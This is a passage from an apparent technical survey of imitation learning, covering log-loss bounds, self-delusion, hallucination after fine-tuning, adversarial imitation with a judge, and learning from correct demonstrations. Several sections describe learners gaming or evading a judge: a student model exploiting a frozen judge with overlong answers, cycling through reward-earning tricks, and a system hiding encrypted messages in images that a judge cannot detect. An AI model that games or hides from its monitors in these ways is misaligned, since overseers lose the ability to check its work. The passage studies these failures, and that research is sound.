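$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat{\pi}}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2\big(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) + \text{an error that shrinks with more data}$$

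If C were 1, training would find the closest policy once it had enough data. For log loss, C grows in proportion to the horizon H, even if every policy gives a reasonable probability to everything the demonstrator does. Without that condition, C can be infinite.

For example, a demonstrator might make 99 of every 100 journeys on clear roads and one on snow, always taking the right action. The learner can choose between only two policies. Policy A is perfect on clear roads, but on snow it takes the right action with a probability of only 0.1 at each decision. Policy B takes the right action with a probability of 0.98 at each decision in both conditions.

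| Decisions per journey | Journeys in which A departs from the demonstrator | Journeys in which B departs | Log loss of A per journey | Log loss of B per journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 2% | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1% | 87% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 23 | 20 |

Log loss selects B at every journey length, even at a thousand decisions, where A behaves exactly like the demonstrator on 99 journeys in a hundred and B almost never does. The comparison of runs counts a snowy journey as at most one failure, but log loss penalises A for every decision in it. More recordings wouldn't help, since these are already the average losses. A larger set of policies would help if it included one that could drive on both surfaces.

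B isn't necessarily the worse driver. If B's slips are harmless and A crashes whenever it snows, most people would choose B. The Hellinger distance limits how much reward can be lost under the least favourable way of scoring the runs, but the distribution of behaviour alone doesn't determine whether the actual scoring is that unfavourable.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different method, the ρ-estimator, avoids the growth with H. It compares policies two at a time by the probabilities they give to whole runs, and caps how much any single run can count. In the example, each journey of a thousand decisions counts once, and about 99 of every 100 journeys favour A. The method is impractical for large networks because it has to search for the policy whose worst comparison with any other policy is as good as possible. A compromise that takes less computation is to train several policies with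 log loss on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among them. This makes the guarantee more reliable but does not remove the factor of H.

They also prove that, even with unlimited data, C must grow at least in proportion to H for methods that add up a separate loss for each decision, if each decision has its own parameters. They call this the next-token prediction barrier, because language models are trained this way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They acknowledge a weakness in the proof, which uses a case where the best policy's squared distance is only 2 to the power of −H. For 20 decisions that is about one in a million, and twenty times as much is still negligible. For a simple family of text models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm of any kind can do very much better. If the text has only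 two symbols, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to about H/K for any fixed K by using more computation.

All of this is consistent with Cohen if "near-optimal" is defined strictly enough. Log loss doesn't amplify errors when some available policy is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, a measure that heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the demonstrator does. Policy A is close to the demonstrator in most journeys, but not in chi-squared divergence.

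### A demonstrator who knows more

A bigger network could learn to drive on snow as well, but not to act on a fact that only the demonstrator knows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model trained on recordings that leave out this knowledge predicts each box with probability one half, which is the best possible prediction. Once a box is open, the model predicts a prize with certainty, because every box the expert opened in the recordings held one.

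If the model then chooses the box itself, it finds the frog half the time, and it still predicts the prize with certainty before looking. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, but the model's own choice is a coin toss. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. In their notation, θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is what follows. A model that treats its own action as it would treat the expert's computes

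$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

when it should leave out the middle factor:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The "do" marks the action as an intervention. The model brought the action about, so it carries no information about θ, though its consequences do.

Their second example has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 first and wins nothing. The probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model counts its own pull as evidence, the probability instead rises to 33%, because the pull counts six to one in favour of lever 3 and the loss only three to one against it. The model is then more likely to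 pull lever 3 again, even though it lost. In three simulated runs of twenty pulls, this model settled on a wrong lever twice, and in one of those runs it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times. In three runs of the corrected version, the model was mostly pulling the best lever by the end.

Collecting more recordings or using a more expressive model doesn't remove this error. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy much like DAgger, in which the learner trains on histories that contain its own uninformed choices, labelled by an expert who knows the hidden fact. Recordings can't replace this expert. If the learner pulls lever 3 where the recorded expert pulled lever 1, the recording doesn't show what would have followed, and a continuation from another recording may come from a game with a different best lever. The problem is small when the learner's observations soon reveal the hidden fact, as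 they do in many tasks.

The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes how a clone copies a person's habits of asking and checking even when its own knowledge or ability differs. A person who knows a subject well seldom stops to ask about it. A clone that knows less will ask just as seldom, guess at what the person would have known, and act on the guess as confidently as if it had observed the fact. A clone that is poor at mental arithmetic will use a calculator no more often than a person who is good at it. Engineers can try to give the clone all the information the person had, but if they forget something, the clone will guess without warning. A clone that knows more than the person will ask for information it doesn't need.

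### Language models and unfamiliar facts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used a version of this argument in 2023 to explain why language models make things up, or hallucinate. A language model first learns to predict text. It then usually goes through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on questions paired with good answers, which is behavioural cloning. In a talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman gave the example of a question asking for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Training on the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to say what it knows if it has already learned the title, but to answer without knowing if it hasn't. The people who write the answers generally can't tell whether the model already knows them.

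Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that in the second case the model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm. But fine-tuning is supposed to teach general habits, so the model may instead learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it has the fact. A reader objected in a comment on the essay, citing OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models that had only imitated written answers hallucinated less than the original model and less than models trained further on human ratings.

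Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) later tested the argument under more controlled conditions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions, where the answers to questions the model didn't know were always B or C and the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions, the model tended to give the right letter if the subject was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C.

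Kang and colleagues call this a blind guess. When the model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by predicting the kind of answer that unfamiliar questions usually have. "I don't know" isn't among those answers, because the people who wrote them knew what to answer. Like the robot's slow stack, saying "I don't know" is something the demonstrator would approve of from the learner but never had a reason to do.

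Researchers replaced the answers to trivia questions that were unfamiliar to a model with "I don't know", and the model learned to reply that way to new unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's use of the phrase did not depend on whether a question was familiar. The labels have to match what the learner doesn't know, and a recording of the demonstrator contains no information about that.

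Rewards can also teach a model when to decline to answer. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when it scored 0, the model increasingly declined to answer. Under the second rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 60%. The researchers set that threshold through their choice of scores, much as whoever labelled the stacks decided to ignore speed.

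Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar answers can also make it worse at recalling facts it could already produce. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably a Google model could already produce them, then varied the share of unknown facts in its fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its test accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. When they trained it only on unknown facts and stopped at the best point, it still correctly answered 95.6% of questions about facts it had known well. After 50 passes through the data, that fell to 55.8%. Stopping early avoided most of the damage because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

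Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a different cause for this result, though it looks like support for Schulman. They taught a small model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real city names, like "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the damage came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should cause it. With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. The new facts apparently overwrote real facts about places with similar names.

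Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of this by keeping a copy of the model from early in training and penalising later versions for drifting from that copy's predictions. In their main experiment, which used real facts, the penalty cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

Their result doesn't refute Schulman's argument, because they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, and the experiments of Kang and colleagues are more relevant to those. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts seems both to make a model get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly and to make it invent answers to questions it could never answer.

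Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove the knowledge gap from ordinary fine-tuning data. A second model split about 3,500 human-written answers into claims and asked the learner five questions about each claim. The second model then rewrote the answers without the claims the learner couldn't recall consistently, which were about a fifth of those that depended on knowledge. A simpler method, which trains the learner on answers it wrote itself, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because those answers contained the learner's own mistakes.

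Becker and colleagues then asked for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 4 of the requests, and 36% of its claims were supported by the person's Wikipedia article. After fine-tuning on the rewritten answers, it refused 252, and 56% of the claims in the biographies it did write were supported. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but supported ones also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. The refusals were mostly justified, since nearly all concerned people about whom the model had made things up after ordinary fine-tuning.

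## Training against a judge that tries to tell learner from demonstrator

Behavioural cloning scores each prediction separately, and only in situations that the demonstrator reached, whereas adversarial imitation scores what the learner does when it acts. A second model, called the discriminator or judge, learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the learner trains to make that harder. If the learner's car drifts towards the edge of the road, the judge can easily identify it, because the demonstrator's recordings contain hardly any views from there. A judge that does no better than chance does not by itself show that the learner behaves as well as the demonstrator.

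### Matching average features

In an early version, the judge was only a list of weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the difficulty of writing down a reward for driving. They could drive competently, but doubted that they could say exactly how much a collision, a short following distance or a change of lane should count. They therefore assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, with unknown weights. If φ(s) lists the k feature values in situation s, each between 0 and 1, a policy's feature expectations are

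$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. With weights w, the policy's average reward is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, a small mismatch in features also means a small difference in reward:

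$$|\,w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi^*)\,| \;\le\; \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi^*)\|$$

where π* is the demonstrator's policy.

The algorithm starts with a random policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It adds that policy to the list and searches for weights again, stopping when no weights give the demonstrator more than a small lead. An engineer can then pick a policy from the list, or a program can draw one at random before each run, with probabilities that make the average features match the demonstrator's. The weights need not be the demonstrator's own, since the guarantee depends only on matching the features.

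The number of recorded runs the algorithm requires depends on the number of features, not on the number of situations. For 15 features, an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible reward and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 runs. In practice, far fewer can be enough. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, which used 15 features, one of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm learned each style from that single recording. The car travelled faster than all the other traffic, so it had to change lanes or leave the road to avoid a crash.

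The "nice" style avoided collisions, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The learner picked up both. The nice imitator was in collision 0.01% of the time. The nasty imitator was in collision 13.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for its demonstrator, so it did well by the demonstrator's standard. For the nasty style, the algorithm had arrived at weights that rewarded collisions.

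The guarantee extends only to rewards that the features can express. The simulated highway had no traffic lights, and none of the 15 features recorded whether the car had run a red light. On ordinary streets, a learner could therefore match the demonstrator on all 15 features and still run every red light.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the list of features with a neural network that learns for itself which differences to look for. What they match is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy is in each situation and takes each action there, again counting later steps for less:

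$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

A policy's average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of ρ(s,a) times the reward for that situation and action. A policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure ρ therefore earns the same average reward as the demonstrator under any reward function of situation and action, with no need to choose features.

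Janson's faulty clone predicts the recordings almost perfectly, but its occupancy measure is far from the demonstrator's because it spends about a tenth of its time in the ditch.

A perfect match to the recordings would be useless, since a finite set of recordings leaves out most situations and the learner would have to avoid all of those. A network that generalises between similar situations gets round this. Ho and Ermon's objective is

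$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)$$

D(s,a) is the judge's probability that a situation-action pair came from the learner. Training adjusts D to make the expression larger and the learner's policy π to make it smaller. The last term, weighted by λ, favours more random policies. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

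One round of training goes like this:

1. The learner acts in a simulator, and the program records the pairs it produces (50,000 of them in the harder tasks).
2. The judge's network takes one small step towards giving high values of D to the learner's pairs and low values to the demonstrator's.
3. Each of the learner's pairs receives a cost of log D. This is close to zero if the pair is obviously the learner's and very negative if it looks like the demonstrator's.
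4. For each action, the program adds up the costs that came after it, and the policy shifts towards actions with lower totals. A limit on the size of the shift keeps noise in these estimates from doing much damage.

Cloning lacks the sum over later costs. With that sum, an action that looks harmless but leads to the ditch carries the cost of every step spent there.

Ho and Ermon compared this with cloning on simulated bodies that had to run, hop or reach. The demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, and each recorded run supplied only about 50 pairs. The table gives scores as percentages, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator's score.

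| Task | Recorded runs (fewest / most) | Cloning, fewest | Adversarial, fewest | Cloning, most | Adversarial, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 1 | 101 | 95 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −4 | 101 | 84 | 108 |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 0 | 73 | 24 | 102 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 39 | 76 | 77 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 13 | 107 | 59 | 108 |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 82 | −61 | 98 | 89 |

With few recordings the difference is very large. Cloning mostly catches up as recordings accumulate, though not steadily. On Walker, it scored 89% with 11 runs but 24% with 25. The exception is Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target. Cloning did better there, perhaps because an arm can't fall over after a small error.

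The adversarial learner needs few recordings but a great deal of practice, whereas cloning needs no practice. On Humanoid, it had as few as 4,000 recorded pairs and took 75 million steps in the simulator, about as many as it took to train the demonstrator from the true reward. A real robot making 50 decisions a second would need 17 days of continuous attempts to take that many steps, and many of those attempts would end in a fall.

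### What the practice buys

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, put cloning, DAgger and adversarial imitation into one framework. In each case they imagine a judge that looks for the function on which learner and demonstrator differ most, and let ε be the largest average difference per decision that remains after training. With a horizon of H decisions and recoverability u, the most the learner can lose is, ignoring constant factors:

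| Method | Where the comparison takes place | What it requires | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | the demonstrator's situations | recordings | εH² |
| Adversarial imitation | whole runs of both | recordings and a simulator or real trials | εH |
| DAgger and similar methods | the learner's situations | a simulator or real trials, and a demonstrator on call | εuH |

The improvement from H² to H is easy to misread because ε is a different quantity in each row. Janson's faulty clone has an ε of about 0.0001 on the demonstrator's situations, so εH² allows a loss of 100 units in a run of 1,000 decisions. On the clone's own runs, a judge can find it in the ditch about a tenth of the time, so ε is about 0.1 and εH is also 100. The policy is no better, but the training error is now large enough to reveal the fault, and reducing that error improves the policy.

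Reducing the gap the judge detects between learner and demonstrator can be very hard. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a tree-shaped task, where every action leads to a new branch. With three actions and 20 decisions there are about 3.5 billion possible runs, and a learner that compares whole runs may have to search among them. Cloning instead faces 20 separate choices between three actions. Long tasks also remain difficult when the learner can't recover from a mistake. A fixed error rate in even one situation can still reduce performance by an amount proportional to H², where H is the task's length, so mistakes have to become rarer as the task gets longer.

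In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on simulated bodies, one of their adversarial methods learned the HalfCheetah task from far fewer recordings than cloning needed. But cloning also reached the best performance once it had enough data, which they take as a sign that compounding error was slight in these tasks. The results are therefore better evidence that training against a judge reduces the number of recordings needed than that it corrects compounding error.

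### What the judge can and can't detect

All of these bounds cover only the differences that the judge can detect. Taylor and colleagues, who proposed training a question-answering system against a judge, noted that if the judge can assess grammar but not content, the system will learn only to be grammatical. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would pass. More training doesn't help, because a weak judge is already doing no better than chance at telling the system from the demonstrator, so its feedback can't correct the remaining errors.

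A judge can also pick up on a difference that is real but unhelpful. Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The judge may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human." A learner trained on that rule will try to collect stars it can't reach, and may end with very few points even though it could have scored as well as the person. The judge could also use the score, but the score is a less reliable clue than the star.

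A perfect judge wouldn't fix this, because Ho and Ermon's objective with the best possible judge is, apart from constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. By that measure, the block-stacking robot was closest to the person when it dropped the blocks every time. Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can optimise any weighted sum of the features as well as the person can, but that assumption fails in the star example.

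Engineers can sometimes choose which features the judge uses. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, where the demonstrator passed trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that matched the average action flew straight into a tree. DAgger's corrections didn't help, because the learner still matched the average. The learner got through when the judge's features measured whether the drone swerved clear in either direction, but someone first had to decide that left and right were equally good.

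### Meeting halfway

Christiano's remedy for the star is to change the demonstrations. The person looks at what the judge has learned, stops collecting stars, and goes on trying to score. The judge then has to find another difference, and the process repeats. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game with three players:

- Hugh, a person, always does the task, and within that constraint tries to do it in a way that looks like the machine's.
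- Arthur, the machine, tries to look like Hugh. It has no other information about the task.
- Eva, the judge, tries to tell them apart.

In the blocks example, the person would slow down and also take ten seconds to stack them. The judge could then no longer identify the robot by its speed, only by a collapsed pile.

The argument that this works starts by supposing that Arthur still fails at the task after training. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell the two players apart. Then the possible ways of doing the task must fall into two groups: those Eva attributes to Hugh, which Arthur can't carry out, and those Eva attributes to Arthur, which Hugh can't carry out. If no such division exists, Arthur learns the task.

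Christiano calls what can be learned this way the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, and it may be much weaker than either player's own abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. Tools can enlarge the intersection. For example, a person could play the video game through a computer-controlled character that accepts commands like "move to point X", which would remove most of the human quirks from the character's path.

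The scheme is appealing because nothing in it searches for actions with large effects on the world. Arthur only tries to make his actions hard for Eva to distinguish from Hugh's, and Hugh does all the planning about the task. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she can also tell that it is probably Arthur's, since Hugh would almost certainly not take it. The operators can then block any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's. Hugh also doesn't have to work constantly, because Arthur's actions normally go ahead and the system pauses only occasionally for Hugh to supply an alternative for Eva to compare.

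The approach depends mostly on the judge, which has to recognise failure at the task, including failures that nobody thought to demonstrate. Hugh also has to understand the judge well enough to know what to change. Christiano suggests that Hugh could learn this by trial and error, or that the judge could be transparent or trained to explain its verdicts. He also warns that if the judge is trained only on the learner's latest behaviour, the learner could keep returning to old strategies that the judge no longer recognises. He recommends training the judge against every strategy that has appeared so far.

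### Evidence from simulated bodies and driving

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks to find out which parts of these methods affect performance. One of their results weakens the case for the judge. Ho and Ermon's formula gives the learner a positive reward at every step, so a longer run earns more regardless of what the learner does. In half of the tasks, a run ends early if the robot falls over or drops what it is holding, and good performance mostly means staying upright for longer. On those tasks this reward did much better than two alternatives, but its advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added an explicit end state that removes the bonus for long runs. They conclude that much of the learning came from the bonus and not from imitation.

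Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid are all tasks of this kind. The results on them in Ho and Ermon's comparison may therefore be partly due to a built-in preference for not falling over. HalfCheetah isn't such a task, and the adversarial learner matched the demonstrator there with four recordings, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation.

The best reward formula also depended on whether the demonstrations came from people or from trained programs, which most research uses. On a task in which people had opened a door with a simulated hand, the learner did better when the judge compared only the situations and not the actions. Orsini and colleagues doubt that methods tested only on programs' demonstrations will work well with human ones. They also tested Ho and Ermon's suggestion that starting from a clone would reduce the practice needed. It helped very little, because the untrained judge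 quickly spoiled the clone.

Work on driving has combined the judge with other methods. *SHAIL* (2022), a method for urban roads, matches occupancy measures as Ho and Ermon do, but it uses a high-level controller to choose between several low-level behaviours, and the controller's design takes safety into account separately from the matching.

### Evidence from language models

Companies and researchers often train a small language model, the student, on text written by a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher is available only through a paid service, the student can learn only from the text. *SODA* (2026) describes the dominant method as fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which is behavioural cloning.

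Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added a judge. They collected answers to 200,000 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained students with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The judge gives each answer a score D, and its loss on a pair of answers to the same prompt is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(\text{teacher's answer}) - D(\text{student's answer})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

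The judge's loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's. The student trains by reinforcement learning to raise the score of its own answers.

Another model, GPT-4o, graded the results. On prompts like those in training, the largest student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after plain fine-tuning and 52.1 after training against the judge, compared with the teacher's 51.7. On a different set of prompts, fine-tuning lowered its score from 49.1 to 48.2, while training against the judge raised it to 50.4. These differences are small, but they were in the same direction for all five students, and human raters preferred the adversarially trained students' answers more than half the time in nearly every comparison. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the adversarially trained one did, but scored lower.

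Ye and colleagues also trained a student against a judge they had stopped updating. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting a weakness in the judge by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when the judge kept learning. When they skipped the judge's initial training, the student scored slightly lower than one trained with plain fine-tuning. They chose which version of each student to report partly by checking that its answers were of acceptable length, so some of the quality control came from outside the training.

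Mathematics gives a sharper test, because a program can check whether an answer that passes the judge is also right. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models to reason, using as demonstrations expert answers that contain no reasoning. Their judge receives the expert's answer and the learner's without labels, reasons about them, and either tries to pick out the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both learner and judge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of varied problems. The last column is for models trained with a program that checks each answer.

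| Task and parameters | Before training | Fine-tuning | Judge | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the expert's answer but not how to find it. With the judge, the model could try any line of reasoning and earn a reward if its answer passed as the expert's. On Countdown, it learned to propose combinations, check them and go back when they failed.

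The smaller model scores 3 points lower on Countdown and 10 points lower on DeepMath when trained against the judge than when trained with the checker. Checking a Countdown answer takes a little arithmetic, but checking a DeepMath answer often requires solving the problem. The larger gap on DeepMath is what one would expect if the learner's performance is limited by what the judge can detect, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

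Cai and colleagues also observed the circling that Christiano described. When the judge's examples came only from recent answers, the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks that earned rewards, and the smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.4%, no better than fine-tuning. Drawing half of the examples from a store of all past answers prevented this. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem with Ye and colleagues' method. The reward depends on which of the student's answers the judge trained against, and keeping some comparisons throughout training makes the reward more stable.

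Results were less settled for poetry, which has no checker. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the human original in 25% of cases, compared with 6% after fine-tuning, but the rewards fluctuated during training. Cai and colleagues couldn't extract a short, stable description of what the judge rewarded, even though the judge wrote out its reasons, and it preferred very different answers at different points in training. This makes meeting halfway harder, because the person has to work out what the judge rewards and adapt to it.

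### Indistinguishable and acceptable

If even the best possible judge does no better than chance, the learner has the demonstrator's faults at the demonstrator's rate, as the nasty driver's imitator nearly did. Removing a fault would make the learner easier to tell from the demonstrator. For example, suppose a judge sees equal numbers of records from the driver who runs one red light in a thousand and from a car that never runs one, and each record covers a thousand lights. If the judge labels a record "driver" when it contains a violation and "car" otherwise, it is right about 82% of the time.

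Training against such a judge would teach the safe car to run red lights. In Ho and Ermon's formula, the pressure to do so is very strong at first. If only the driver ever runs a light, a perfect judge gives that action a D of zero, and the reward for it, −log D, has no upper limit. The pressure against actions the driver never takes is much weaker. If the car swerves onto the pavement, D is 1 and the reward is 0, whereas a step that both take equally often earns 0.69, so one swerve loses at most 0.69 by comparison. The same is true of any harmless movement that the driver happens never to make, because the judge measures how unlike the driver's an action is, not how much harm it does.

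Actual judges are weaker, and even a very capable one can miss some unacceptable conduct. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that is supposed to draw pictures of cats but hides encrypted messages in the least significant digits of the image data. Those digits would otherwise be random, so a judge without the key has no practical way to detect the message, even if it is more intelligent than the system it examines. They also point out that disguising plagiarism in a novel can be easier than detecting it.

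A learner that the judge can't tell from the demonstrator would perform acceptably if every demonstration were acceptable and the judge could detect every unacceptable act. Meeting halfway tries to satisfy the first condition by having Hugh do the task properly every time, and assumes the second. Ordinary recordings satisfy neither condition, because they include the demonstrator's lapses and are labelled only by who acted. A judge trained on them therefore has no information about which differences from the demonstrator are mistakes and which are other good ways of doing the task.

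## Learning what counts as acceptable when many answers are

A maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, but a user needs only one. Log loss and a trained judge both push the learner towards the solutions the demonstrator happened to write. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the set of acceptable answers. A reward function r, here called a standard, describes this set, where r(x, y) is 1 if y is an acceptable answer to question x and 0 otherwise. The learner trains on questions that each come with one acceptable answer. It succeeds on a new question if its answer is acceptable, even if the demonstrator would never have given it.

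A learner can succeed in this sense even when cloning is impossible. Suppose a person writes to 2,000 correspondents and ends every letter with "Regards" or "Best wishes". The ending is always the same for a given correspondent, but there is no pattern across correspondents. A learner trained on 1,000 of the letters has no information about at least 1,000 correspondents. Its probabilities for those will be off by a half on average, so its total variation distance from the person, averaged over all correspondents, is at least a quarter. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of recordings, if there are twice as many possible questions. But both endings are acceptable, so a learner that has never seen a letter can choose an acceptable one every time.

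### Small classes of demonstrators and of standards

A guarantee from finite data requires some limit on the possibilities. For their log-loss guarantee, which bounds the Hellinger distance, Foster and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class Π, and they allow any standard. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the standard belongs to a known class R and allow any demonstrator. For school maths, the first assumption requires a model of how particular students write out their solutions, and the second requires a model of what makes a solution correct.

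If the demonstrations are always correct, assuming a small class of standards is weaker than assuming a small class of demonstrator policies. Each policy in a class Π defines a standard that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give, so Π yields at most |Π| standards. One of these comes from the demonstrator's policy, and it accepts only acceptable answers because the demonstrator never gives a wrong one. A learner that meets this standard therefore meets the real one too. So a method that can learn from any small class of standards can also learn from any small class of demonstrators.

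R can be small even when the policy class Π is large. Suppose R contains a single standard, under which each of 1,000 questions has two acceptable answers. The learner already has the standard, so it needs no demonstrations. But if the demonstrator always answers a given question the same way, there are 2^1000 possible policies, and log|Π| is 693. The guarantee for log loss then requires about 139,000 demonstrations to reach a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01, and they only teach the learner which acceptable answers the demonstrator prefers.

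The comparison fails if the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, because the standard built from the demonstrator's policy also accepts those wrong answers.

### How likelihood can fail

Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate standards. Under the strict standard, only 0 is acceptable, and under the lax one, both answers are. If the strict standard is true, the demonstrator always answers 0, which is consistent with both standards. More recordings can't rule out the lax standard, because correct demonstrations can only rule out standards that are too strict.

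A natural way to maximise likelihood here, which means minimising log loss, is to search all the policies that always satisfy at least one candidate standard. This search includes a policy that answers 0 to the recorded questions and 1 to every other question, because that policy satisfies the lax standard. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, because the loss depends only on the recorded questions. If 1,000 recordings come from a pool of 100,000 questions, this policy is right at most 1% of the time. Joshi and colleagues generalise the example in their first failure theorem, which shows that for any number of recordings and any ε above zero, there is a pool of questions on which some likelihood-maximising policy is right with probability at most ε.

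The word "some" matters because a policy that always answers 0 has the same loss. A real network trained only on 0s would almost certainly answer 0 to new questions, but that is due to how networks generalise, and the loss doesn't guarantee it.

The second failure theorem shows that this problem can remain even if each standard is allowed only one policy, which picks uniformly at random from the answers the standard accepts. Suppose standard A accepts 100 answers to a question and standard B accepts 101, with only one answer in common. B is the correct standard, and the demonstrator always gives the common answer. A's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/100 and B's policy 1/101, so A's policy has the higher likelihood, although it is right only 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of A grows with more data, reaching about 21,000 to one after 1,000 demonstrations. With larger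 sets of answers, the success rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. The cause is misspecification, since neither policy can represent a demonstrator who doesn't choose evenly among the acceptable answers.

Training with log loss can fail even when the learner could choose the demonstrator's policy. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives an example in which every question has three possible answers, of which 1 and 2 are right and 3 is wrong. The demonstrator chooses between 1 and 2 by tossing a coin. The learner can choose this coin-tossing policy or one of many others, each of which favours one right answer to each question, giving it probability 5/8, the other right answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. If no question occurs twice in the data, one of these policies favours every answer the demonstrator gave. Its loss is 0.47 per demonstration, against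 0.69 for the coin-tossing policy, so training selects it, although it is wrong a quarter of the time. The number of policies in this example doubles with every additional question, so a guarantee based on log|Π| does not rule out this failure.

### Weighting the candidate standards

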